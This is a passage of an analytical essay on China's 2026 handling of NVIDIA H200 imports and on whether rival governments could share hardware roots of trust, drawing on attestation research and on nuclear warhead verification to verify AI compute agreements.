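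Few chips were delivered at first. A source told Reuters that the licences were too restrictive and that customers with approval were not yet placing orders (The Decoder, *China greenlights 400,000 Nvidia H200 chip imports for tech giants*). In July the American official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin (2026), *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). By August, deliveries had begun under case-by-case Chinese licences. Each company was allowed up to about 100,000 chips but had to keep most of its allowance outside the mainland (James (2026), *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

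By early November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

The Hong Kong figure comes from two anonymous sources and is hard to reconcile with NVIDIA's accounts. NVIDIA sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products, the family that includes the H200, to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. If that revenue came from 600,000 chips, each sold for $4,000, far below the price of an H200. NVIDIA may have recorded some of the sales in another quarter, or the sources may have overestimated the stock.

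On 17 November Colette Kress, who had become interim chief executive after Huang resigned the week before, said NVIDIA was no longer shipping these products to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent (AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026)).

Chinese companies have turned to the RTX PRO 5500, a less powerful workstation card that complies with the export rules. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million, worth over $35 billion, and total Chinese orders passed six million (Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026)). NVIDIA reportedly expected to make at most three million for the whole world in 2027, and one source said customers might get only 5% to 10% of their orders. On the unofficial market, the price of a server with eight H200s roughly tripled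 in a year to more than 6 million yuan.

At the end of 2026, Chinese companies wanted far more NVIDIA hardware than their own government would allow into the country, Washington would license, or NVIDIA could make. The companies evidently did not consider the alleged backdoors a reason to stop buying.

### Fear, industrial policy or bargaining?

Chinese officials may have feared the chips, wanted to help domestic chipmakers, or wanted something to bargain with in talks with Washington. They could have had more than one of these motives, but each would lead to somewhat different decisions.

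The advice on government work is consistent with a real security fear. So is the Ministry of State Security's warning ten days before the summons, when it said foreign chips might contain deliberate backdoors and suggested Chinese ones for confidential posts. But the H200 belongs to the same generation as the H20 and also depends on NVIDIA's firmware. If officials had believed the H20 contained a working off switch, they would have had little reason to let the country's largest internet companies import the H200. They more likely considered the risk tolerable for a shopping or video service but too high for a ministry.

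Support for domestic chips explains more of the pattern than security concerns do. Chinese officials discouraged the H20 when Huawei already had products of similar performance, then let in some H200s, which Chinese chips could not match. In July 2026 The Information reported that officials would allow limited purchases for training AI models but wanted companies to favour Chinese processors for inference, the work of running finished models. Security concerns could explain part of this split, since inference handles live customer data. But officials also discussed making companies buy a quota of domestic chips before they could import foreign ones, which security concerns can't easily explain because a quota wouldn't make the imported chips safer.

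American officials had also given Beijing a reason to refuse the H20. According to Geopolitechs, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick publicly said that the chip was not advanced and that selling it could help curb Huawei's growth in China. Helping Huawei also serves China's security, because a country with its own chips is harder to cut off. There is much better evidence that China feared dependence than that it feared hidden switches.

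The argument that China objected as a bargaining tactic rests mainly on timing. The summons came days after trade talks in Stockholm and two weeks after Washington lifted its H20 ban (Chen, *For Nvidia*, 2025). Semafor's *China approves first batch of Nvidia H200 chip imports* (2026) interprets the January approvals as a sign of warmer relations before President Trump's planned April visit. The regulator may also have wanted to show Congress that tracking rules would cost American companies sales.

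The US and China hold important meetings so often that almost any Chinese decision falls near one, so timing alone is weak evidence of bargaining. There is no public sign that China offered to admit more chips in return for a concession, and the stock in Hong Kong was still held up as Trump prepared to meet President Xi for the third time that year. Bargaining may have influenced when Beijing acted, but industrial policy better explains which chips it let in and for what uses.

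### Using a chip without relying on its attestation

A Chinese agency that distrusts NVIDIA's signature can still run its own software on NVIDIA's chips in its own building, isolated from outside networks. It never has to request a signed report from a chip. A location check would get no response, and a remote shutdown command could not reach the chips.

Like any isolated buyer, the agency would still depend on NVIDIA's hardware and firmware, and isolation wouldn't protect it from a hidden timer or a chip that needs regular permission to run. The agency could test for these by running a random sample of chips offline for several months before relying on the rest, although the test would miss anything set to trigger later. It could also repeat some calculations on Chinese processors to look for deliberate errors.

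A company like Tencent can't disconnect a service that the public uses, but it can keep the GPUs on an internal network and let other machines handle the traffic. This is weaker than full isolation, especially if the internal network also uses NVIDIA equipment.

Attestation becomes necessary when the person who needs convincing doesn't control the machine:

| Use of the chip | Is the owner's own control enough? |
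|---|---|
| Training a model in a state's own data centre | Yes |
| Running a model for the state's ministries on an isolated network | Yes, if the ministries trust the staff |
| Renting chips in another country | No, unless the customer trusts the foreign operator |
| Selling confidential cloud services to foreign companies | No, because they want protection from the operator |
| Running a foreign company's secret model | No, if the company releases its keys only after attestation |
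| Proving to another government what a data centre has computed | No, because that government has no reason to believe the owner's records |

China's import policy makes some companies keep most of their H200s outside the mainland, where they can't rely on buildings and networks under Chinese control. If they put the chips in a Malaysian data centre, for example, they have to trust its operator or rely on an American signature. American officials can also learn more about these companies abroad, because a US rule that took effect on 16 November 2026 requires overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies to identify their end users (Tang (2026), *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). If Beijing's main worry had been American surveillance or remote control, bringing the chips home and isolating them would have made more sense.

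The last use in the table would matter if China and the United States ever agreed to limit the training of powerful AI models. China could show American inspectors the logs from an isolated data centre, but its own software would have produced them, and the inspectors could not tell whether someone had edited them. Reports signed with NVIDIA's key might satisfy Washington, but China would then be relying on the company it had accused. If the reports were signed with Huawei's key instead, the United States would have to rely on a Chinese company. Some researchers have therefore proposed hardware that both governments could verify.

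## Could rival governments share one hardware root of trust?

Suppose the United States and China agree that neither will train an AI model above a certain size without notifying the other. American inspectors then need to know what a Chinese data centre has been computing, so the two governments install a device there that signs reports about the work. China is the host and the United States the inspector, though a real agreement would put a matching device in an American data centre. Both governments will accept the device only if they believe three things about it:

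- It reports truthfully, even though it sits in the host's building.
- It leaks nothing beyond the agreed report, such as the weights of the host's models.
- The other side can't use it to switch the data centre off.

Computer scientists call these properties integrity, confidentiality and availability. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) points out that different kinds of trusted computer achieve different subsets of the three.

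Nuclear arms control has dealt with the first two for decades. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) explains that inspectors *authenticate* an instrument to confirm that nobody has tampered with it, and hosts *certify* it to confirm that it is safe and neither stores nor transmits secrets. Availability matters more for a device that controls AI chips, because it could disable a whole data centre, whereas a broken measuring instrument doesn't disable the warhead.

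### One side holds the key, the other holds the machine

Today's attestation would satisfy only one of the two governments, because a single chipmaker, such as NVIDIA or Huawei, holds the root key and must obey its own government.

Better software doesn't remove this problem. Thijsman and colleagues designed a protected virtual machine in which organisations that distrust each other can run code together. They agree on a list of permitted data flows, which nobody can change afterwards and each organisation can check in the attestation report. But the prototype runs on AMD's SEV-SNP, so every participant still has to trust AMD.

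The host could also attack the device, since it has physical possession for years and can buy identical chips to practise on. Researchers with physical access have already extracted attestation keys from current server chips, and a government could spend far more on the task than a university can. With an extracted key, the host could sign a report that its chips had been idle when they had been training a model. A neutral chipmaker wouldn't prevent this, because the host would be attacking the machine itself.

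Specialists doubt that better engineering will solve the problem soon. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites one who said that security researchers had been able to break the guarantees of every hardware security module they had got hold of. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) therefore argues for hardware that is tamper-evident, meaning that interference leaves traces, instead of tamper-proof, and compares this to the standard that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) applies to nuclear material. This aim is more realistic, but a shared root of trust would still need inspectors to visit and look for the traces.

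### Two makers, two signatures

If neither government will accept the other's root, the device could contain both roots. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), a report for the British research agency ARIA, develops this idea. In its design, a small "guarantee processor" sits beside the AI chip inside a secure enclosure and produces verifiable claims about what the chip has done or will do.

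Two blocs that distrust each other could each design and make a guarantee processor to the same specification. All traffic would pass through both processors, and the device could lock down if their outputs differed. Each bloc could also build its own enclosure, with one inside the other. Aarne and Petrie think the extra cost would be bearable, for example if security rose from 5% to 10% of overhead. A country outside both blocs could also trust the device, as long as the blocs didn't collude.

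The drawback of this design is that either side can stop the machine by refusing to sign. Suppose each root has an independent 5% chance of being corrupted during the agreement. Forging a report requires both signatures, so the risk is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25%. Now suppose each side also has an independent 5% chance of refusing to sign. The chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.0975, or 9.75%. Compared with a single root, forgery is 20 times less likely and stoppage is almost twice as likely.

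| Signing rule | Chance of forgery | Chance of stoppage |
|---|---|---|
| One root signs | 5% | 5% |
| Both of two roots must sign | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| Either of two roots may sign | 9.75% | 0.25% |
| Any two of three roots must sign | About 0.7% | About 0.7% |

Nobody knows the real probabilities, and the result depends even more on whether the roots are independent. A 1% chance of an event that corrupts both roots together would raise the risk of forgery under the two-signature rule from 0.25% to about 1.25%.

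Two processors with different brand names could come from the same factory, since the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). They could also share a design tool, a licensed core or a mistake in the common specification. The blocs could avoid the shared factory by using their own older production lines, but a slower processor might hold up the AI chip. Ansari notes that published research has not yet addressed how passing all of a chip's traffic through such a processor affects performance.

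Two separately designed processors would still be in the host's building, where the same method might extract the signing keys from both. Even if neither has been tampered with, they will sign the same false report if the equipment around them supplies the same false measurements.

The two roots of trust behind the health ministry's rented server don't provide this kind of protection, because they attest to different parts of the machine and an attacker who corrupts either one may get the data. The same government can also give orders to both companies. Having two roots therefore raises the ministry's risk of stoppage without lowering its risk of forgery.

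### A root key in shares

Two governments could instead jointly control a single root key by using threshold signatures. The signing key is split into shares, and an agreed number of holders must take part in each signature, but nobody ever has to assemble the whole key.

The main proposals for AI verification include parts of a shared root of trust. Baker and colleagues suggest revoking an untrusted chipmaker's key so that it can no longer approve firmware, and giving that power to a chosen inspector. They also discuss requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. Aarne and Petrie consider requiring several approvers, or a supermajority of them, to agree on each update to a device's rules, with a baseline set of rules to fall back on.

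A jointly held root would stop either government from certifying an imitation device by itself, but it wouldn't make the chips trustworthy. A chip's manufacturer may know the secret inside it, and the chip would still have a valid certificate signed by both governments.

Adding a third holder of a share of the signing key would make both forgery and stoppage less likely, since any two holders could sign and no single holder could block them. The rivals would then have to find a third party that neither can secretly control.

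Many governments have misjudged a neutral supplier before. Crypto AG, a company in neutral Switzerland, sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries. The CIA and West Germany's intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought the company in 1970 and had it sell machines whose messages they could read. The BND left in the early 1990s. Iran was suspicious enough to arrest one of the company's salesmen in 1992, but the CIA continued the operation until 2018. Journalists at The Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF published the operation's internal history in 2020.

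A customer that had insisted on one Swiss and one American signature would in effect have had a single root. But the Soviet Union and China never bought the machines. The case suggests that close rivals would refuse a neutral supplier, while countries with less expertise or fewer alternatives might accept one and be deceived. An international body holding one share of a root key could at least publish a log of everything it signed. Readers of the log could spot an unexplained signature, but they couldn't tell from it who had told the body to sign.

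### Designs that both sides can read

Aarne and Petrie prefer a joint design if the two sides can work together. Publishing an existing design may not be enough, because a hidden weakness can look like an ordinary engineering choice. They cite suspicions that the US National Security Agency weakened two American encryption standards in this way. In a joint project, either side could demand a reason for each choice and reject any without a good one.

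Such a project could build on OpenTitan and Caliptra, which are open-source designs for security chips, and on seL4, a small operating system core whose developers proved it correct mathematically. Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025 that such proofs were laborious, but that AI could reduce the work. AI systems have since become far better at computer-checked proofs, so this part of the project is probably getting easier. Physical protection is harder to judge because no comparable proof exists for an enclosure meant to resist drilling, freezing or radiation. Aarne and Petrie expect the enclosure to need the closest collaboration.

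Small circuits are easier to check than large ones. An NVIDIA H100 has 80 billion transistors, whereas one proposed circuit for checking a chip's licence would need fewer than 40,000, according to Ansari. But a government that examined the small circuit would still have to confirm that it was properly connected to the rest of the chip. Baker and colleagues warn that it could otherwise be a decoy. The small circuit also depends on the rest of the chip for information about what the chip is doing.

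### Destroying a random sample

Governments that agreed on a design would still need to check that the factory followed it. Aarne and Petrie propose that representatives of each bloc watch production, that an independent party test every guarantee processor, and that inspectors examine about one in 1,000 finished devices more closely. Some would go to a laboratory for the destructive layer-by-layer analysis described earlier.

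Suppose somebody has altered 1% of the chips in a large shipment, and the inspectors pick 300 at random. The chance that all 300 are sound is 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times, or about 5%. The inspectors therefore find at least one altered chip with a probability of:

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95, or 95%

The size of the shipment hardly matters, as long as it is much larger than the sample. At $30,000 per H100, a price Baker and colleagues use, the destroyed chips would cost $9 million, or 0.3% of the price of 100,000 chips.

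The odds of detection fall quickly if fewer chips are altered. With one altered chip in 1,000, a sample of 300 finds one only 26% of the time, and inspectors would have to destroy about 3,000 chips to get back to 95%. At Aarne and Petrie's rate of one inspection per 1,000 devices, the chance that inspectors examine at least one compromised device is 63% for a batch of 1,000 compromised devices and 1% for a batch of ten.

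How much this matters depends on what the agreement is meant to prevent. A state trying to train a large model in secret would have to compromise many devices, so random inspection is a serious deterrent. But Aarne and Petrie note that someone trying to steal a powerful model from the protected system might need to compromise only one device. An affordable sample is unlikely to find a single altered chip among 100,000.

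These calculations also assume that the laboratory always recognises an altered chip. If it notices the alteration only half the time, the chance of success with 300 chips falls from 95% to 78%. Baker and colleagues suggest speeding up the work by grinding each of many copies of a chip down to a different layer. That works if every copy has the same alteration, but if only one chip in 100 is altered, the laboratory could easily look at the wrong layer of that chip and find nothing.

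Sampling can reassure the host as well. If the inspectors bring 20 monitoring devices, the host can choose ten at random to take apart and install the others. The inspectors can't know which devices the host will install, so they would run a considerable risk of being caught if they hid a transmitter in even a few. But neither side can find a flaw in the shared design by sampling, because the flawed chips would match the design.

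### Checks outside the AI chip

A sceptical government could avoid relying on signatures from AI chips at all. Baker and colleagues describe six separate ways to check compliance, and only one uses security features inside the chips. Two more use devices attached from outside:

- Network taps record a random sample of the data that chips exchange, so that inspectors can look for traffic that doesn't fit the declared work.
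- Analogue sensors measure such things as electricity use, which would reveal a large amount of undeclared computing.

The remaining three use whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence services.

The two governments can optimise separate devices for security instead of speed, and can fit some of them to existing chips. The devices, especially the sensors, can also be fairly simple. Baker and colleagues want both sides to vet the designs, inspect the devices and limit how much information can leave the site.

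To check a declared training run, an inspector could repeat randomly chosen parts of it in a "trusted cluster". The inspector would supply and secure the computers so that it could trust their results. The host would supervise their use and control every outside connection so that no model could leave the room.

Both governments would then have to trust another set of computers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that a mutually trusted data centre would require confidence in every company in the supply chain, including NVIDIA, TSMC, Micron and Intel. Building that confidence could take years of collaboration, and the available open-source processors are much slower than AI chips. The inspector could partly avoid the problem by running the host's code on a different kind of chip and comparing the results.

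Outside measurements are also less exact than a report from the chip itself. A small secret project might use less power than an electricity meter's margin of error. Full network taps might require a redesign of the equipment that links the chips, and they can't read encrypted traffic unless someone shares the key. Confidential computing on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs encrypts those links, so taps on them would face this problem.

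Inspectors remain the most widely accepted tool. In Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison of eight proposals for international AI agreements, seven include on-site inspectors and four include on-chip verification. Baker and colleagues think methods that rely on people could start soonest, although their effectiveness depends on how well a government can keep its accomplices loyal. They think determined states will probably be able to get around both on-chip and off-chip methods until much more research is done.

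### Thirty years of warhead instruments

Rival governments have already tried to build instruments that both sides could trust to verify nuclear warheads. Measuring an object's radiation can confirm that it is a warhead, but a full measurement also reveals how the warhead works. Engineers therefore put an "information barrier" between the detector and the inspector. The barrier processes the secret data and shows only whether the object passed or failed.

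The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on a shared verification system from 1996 to 2002 under the Trilateral Initiative. *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001), written by experts from all three parties, describes the planned instrument. It would check whether an object contained plutonium, whether the plutonium was of the type used in weapons, and whether there was more than an agreed amount.

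The host feared leaks, so the experts kept secret data only in memory that loses its contents without power. A security circuit would cut the power if anyone opened the instrument during a secret measurement. The inspector feared cheating, so the experts separated that circuit from the measuring equipment. The equipment received no signal showing whether an object was secret or an ordinary test sample, so it couldn't measure test samples correctly while falsifying the results for secret objects. AI inspectors would want a device that monitors training runs to be equally unable to distinguish tests from real monitoring.

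Secrecy made the instrument harder to maintain and calibrate. Two American prototypes developed intermittent faults that appeared only in the secure mode, where engineers could see no diagnostic information, so they spent a long time looking for the causes. Inspectors could calibrate the instrument only with unclassified samples that might be quite unlike a real weapon component.

Thomas Shea, who led the IAEA's side of the project, writes in *The Trilateral Initiative* that the negotiators were close to a model agreement in November 2001, but that the new Bush and Putin administrations did not support the work as their predecessors had. The parties closed the project in 2002 and called it a success. In their final report, they said they had found no technical problem that would prevent the IAEA from carrying out such inspections. The group had chosen its sample sizes to detect the diversion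 of about 1% of the monitored material, the same share as in the chip example above, because it thought a loss of that size could signal a strategic change.

Kütt and Glaser are less satisfied with the technology. In *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (2019), they write that almost 30 years of research had produced no viable and widely accepted inspection system. In their view, the host must be willing to let the system measure real secret objects and the inspector must be able to trust the result, and no system had met both. This doesn't really contradict Shea, because politicians ended the Trilateral Initiative before its instrument had to meet those conditions. The episode shows that rivals can agree on a specification, but not that they would have trusted the finished machine.

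Britain and Norway began a similar project in 2007, the first between a state with nuclear weapons and one without. They agreed on a design and built two prototypes in 2009, one in each country, according to the UK Government (2012). In practice inspections, Norway first played the nuclear state and Britain the inspector, and they later swapped roles. The UK Government's *UK Arms Control Verification Programme* explains that they used radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium to avoid spreading weapons knowledge. A later version was meant to measure plutonium. The project is good evidence that two governments can build an information barrier together, but Britain and Norway are close allies and neither had a strong reason to cheat.

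Kütt and Glaser tried to remove the need for such trust by using very old electronics. Their instrument runs on an Apple IIe home computer, whose 6502 processor dates from the 1970s and has about 4,200 transistors. Enthusiasts have photographed and reconstructed every part of the processor. A manufacturer in the 1970s is also unlikely to have planted a flaw for cheating in a type of inspection nobody had yet designed. The instrument could distinguish radiation sources in two to three minutes, and its spectra were essentially as good as those from a modern detector system.

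An instrument built this year goes further by using no digital processor. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes a circuit made of about 500 ordinary electronic parts, each large enough to X-ray or take apart. Potentially secret signals pass through just 15 of them. The circuit counts neutrons only during time windows that the two governments would negotiate in advance. In tests it distinguished highly enriched uranium from depleted uranium, which stood in for a fake warhead. The team acknowledges that somebody could still substitute a bad component, and that it has not worked out how to authenticate the detector, the power supply or the neutron source.

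These simple instruments work because they check something simple about a static object, whereas an AI data centre runs changing software on thousands of chips all day. An Apple IIe could read an electricity meter or, slowly, check a signature, but it couldn't examine a training run. Governments could therefore use a very simple device to keep the key and count the hours of computing, but they would need far more complicated equipment to learn what the computing was for.

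New START, the nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia that expired in February 2026, set procedures for who held inspection equipment. If the inspectors supplied the equipment, they had to send it to the host country 30 days before an inspection. The host could spend eight hours examining it and partly taking it apart while the inspectors watched. The host also stored it between visits. These procedures protected the host well against hidden transmitters but gave it many opportunities to tamper with the equipment. A host would have even more opportunities to tamper with a permanently installed AI monitor.

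### The case for sharing narrow claims

A shared device can be useful even if the two governments limit it to proving a few claims about a data centre. It could show, for example, that the declared work accounts for the computing time used, that a model has passed a particular safety test, or, with a timed check, that a group of chips is roughly where the owner says it is. Shorter reports leave less room for leaking secrets, and a pass or fail result contains only a single bit of information.

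Organisations already use attestation to run joint tests without revealing confidential material to each other. In a pilot that Trask and colleagues describe, evaluators tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on secret questions inside a protected NVIDIA H100 machine, which kept the questions from Google and the model from the evaluators. One of the evaluators was Singapore's AI safety institute, so a foreign public body has accepted American hardware attestation for a narrow purpose.

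This test is weaker evidence about rivals. It ran on Google's cloud, and its secrecy would fail if Google and the hardware maker colluded. Singapore was risking a set of test questions, while China would be risking its most valuable models. The party that launched the machine could also turn it off, which doesn't matter much in a test that either party can repeat.

The two governments could reduce the fear of stoppage by limiting the shared device to reporting. Aarne and Petrie distinguish devices that only verify from devices that enforce rules, and Baker and colleagues describe a licensing system in which the inspector would see each licence but couldn't refuse one. In the example with two signatures, the 9.75% chance of refusal would then be the chance of a missing report, which would give the inspector grounds for suspicion but leave the host's computers running. A two-root device that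 can only report therefore seems much easier to accept than one that can lock the chips, though its usefulness depends on what the governments do when a report is missing.

### The sovereignty objections

Many proposals go beyond reporting. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight, four of which include kill switches. They treat complete shutdown of a data centre as the last resort if monitoring fails, and they explicitly leave objections about sovereignty out of their analysis. A government that had built its hospitals, factories and army around AI would have good reason to refuse a kill switch on its chips, even if it held one of the two keys.

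A thorough joint review of an American AI chip's design would also require the United States to disclose technology that its export controls are meant to keep from China. China would likewise have to reveal its own chip designs, and American experts might find weaknesses in them. Baker and colleagues suggest that the loss of secrecy might be smaller than it appears, partly because spies have reportedly stolen much of this technology already. That argument is unlikely to persuade the officials who enforce the export controls. Small monitoring devices avoid most of the problem, because the two sides could design them openly without revealing how to make a fast AI chip.

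A government would also give up some control for incomplete assurance, because the device can report only on chips in data centres that the inspectors know about. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which had located facilities containing 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. Epoch AI looked only for very large sites, and intelligence agencies could surely find more. But satellite surveillance may miss sites that use less than 10 megawatts, which is enough for about 10,000 H100s. If a rival could train a dangerous model at such a site, even a perfect root of trust in its declared data centres would provide little reassurance.

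Ansari finds that the mechanisms a treaty would need most, such as measuring computation on the chip, are also the least mature. He cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for wide deployment. Britain found at its Huawei centre that even an audit of ordinary software can take longer. The plan also depends on only a few companies making advanced chips, but other countries are trying to build their own factories.

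The objections to sharing control look decisive for now. No government appears to have offered to let a rival hold part of a key that its own data centres need to run, and the Trilateral Initiative failed for political reasons even though it required much less. The case for shared reporting devices is stronger, especially if they use simple electronics that both sides can take apart and inspectors also visit. It will become convincing only when two real rivals let such a device measure something secret.

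The health ministry would gain little directly from such an agreement. It might learn from a monitor built by the US and China that a data centre had followed the rules on training, but it would still depend on American chips to protect its patient records. Reducing that dependence would require a second, independent root of trust in the processors that handle the records, and none of the proposals for arms control between rivals is designed to provide one.
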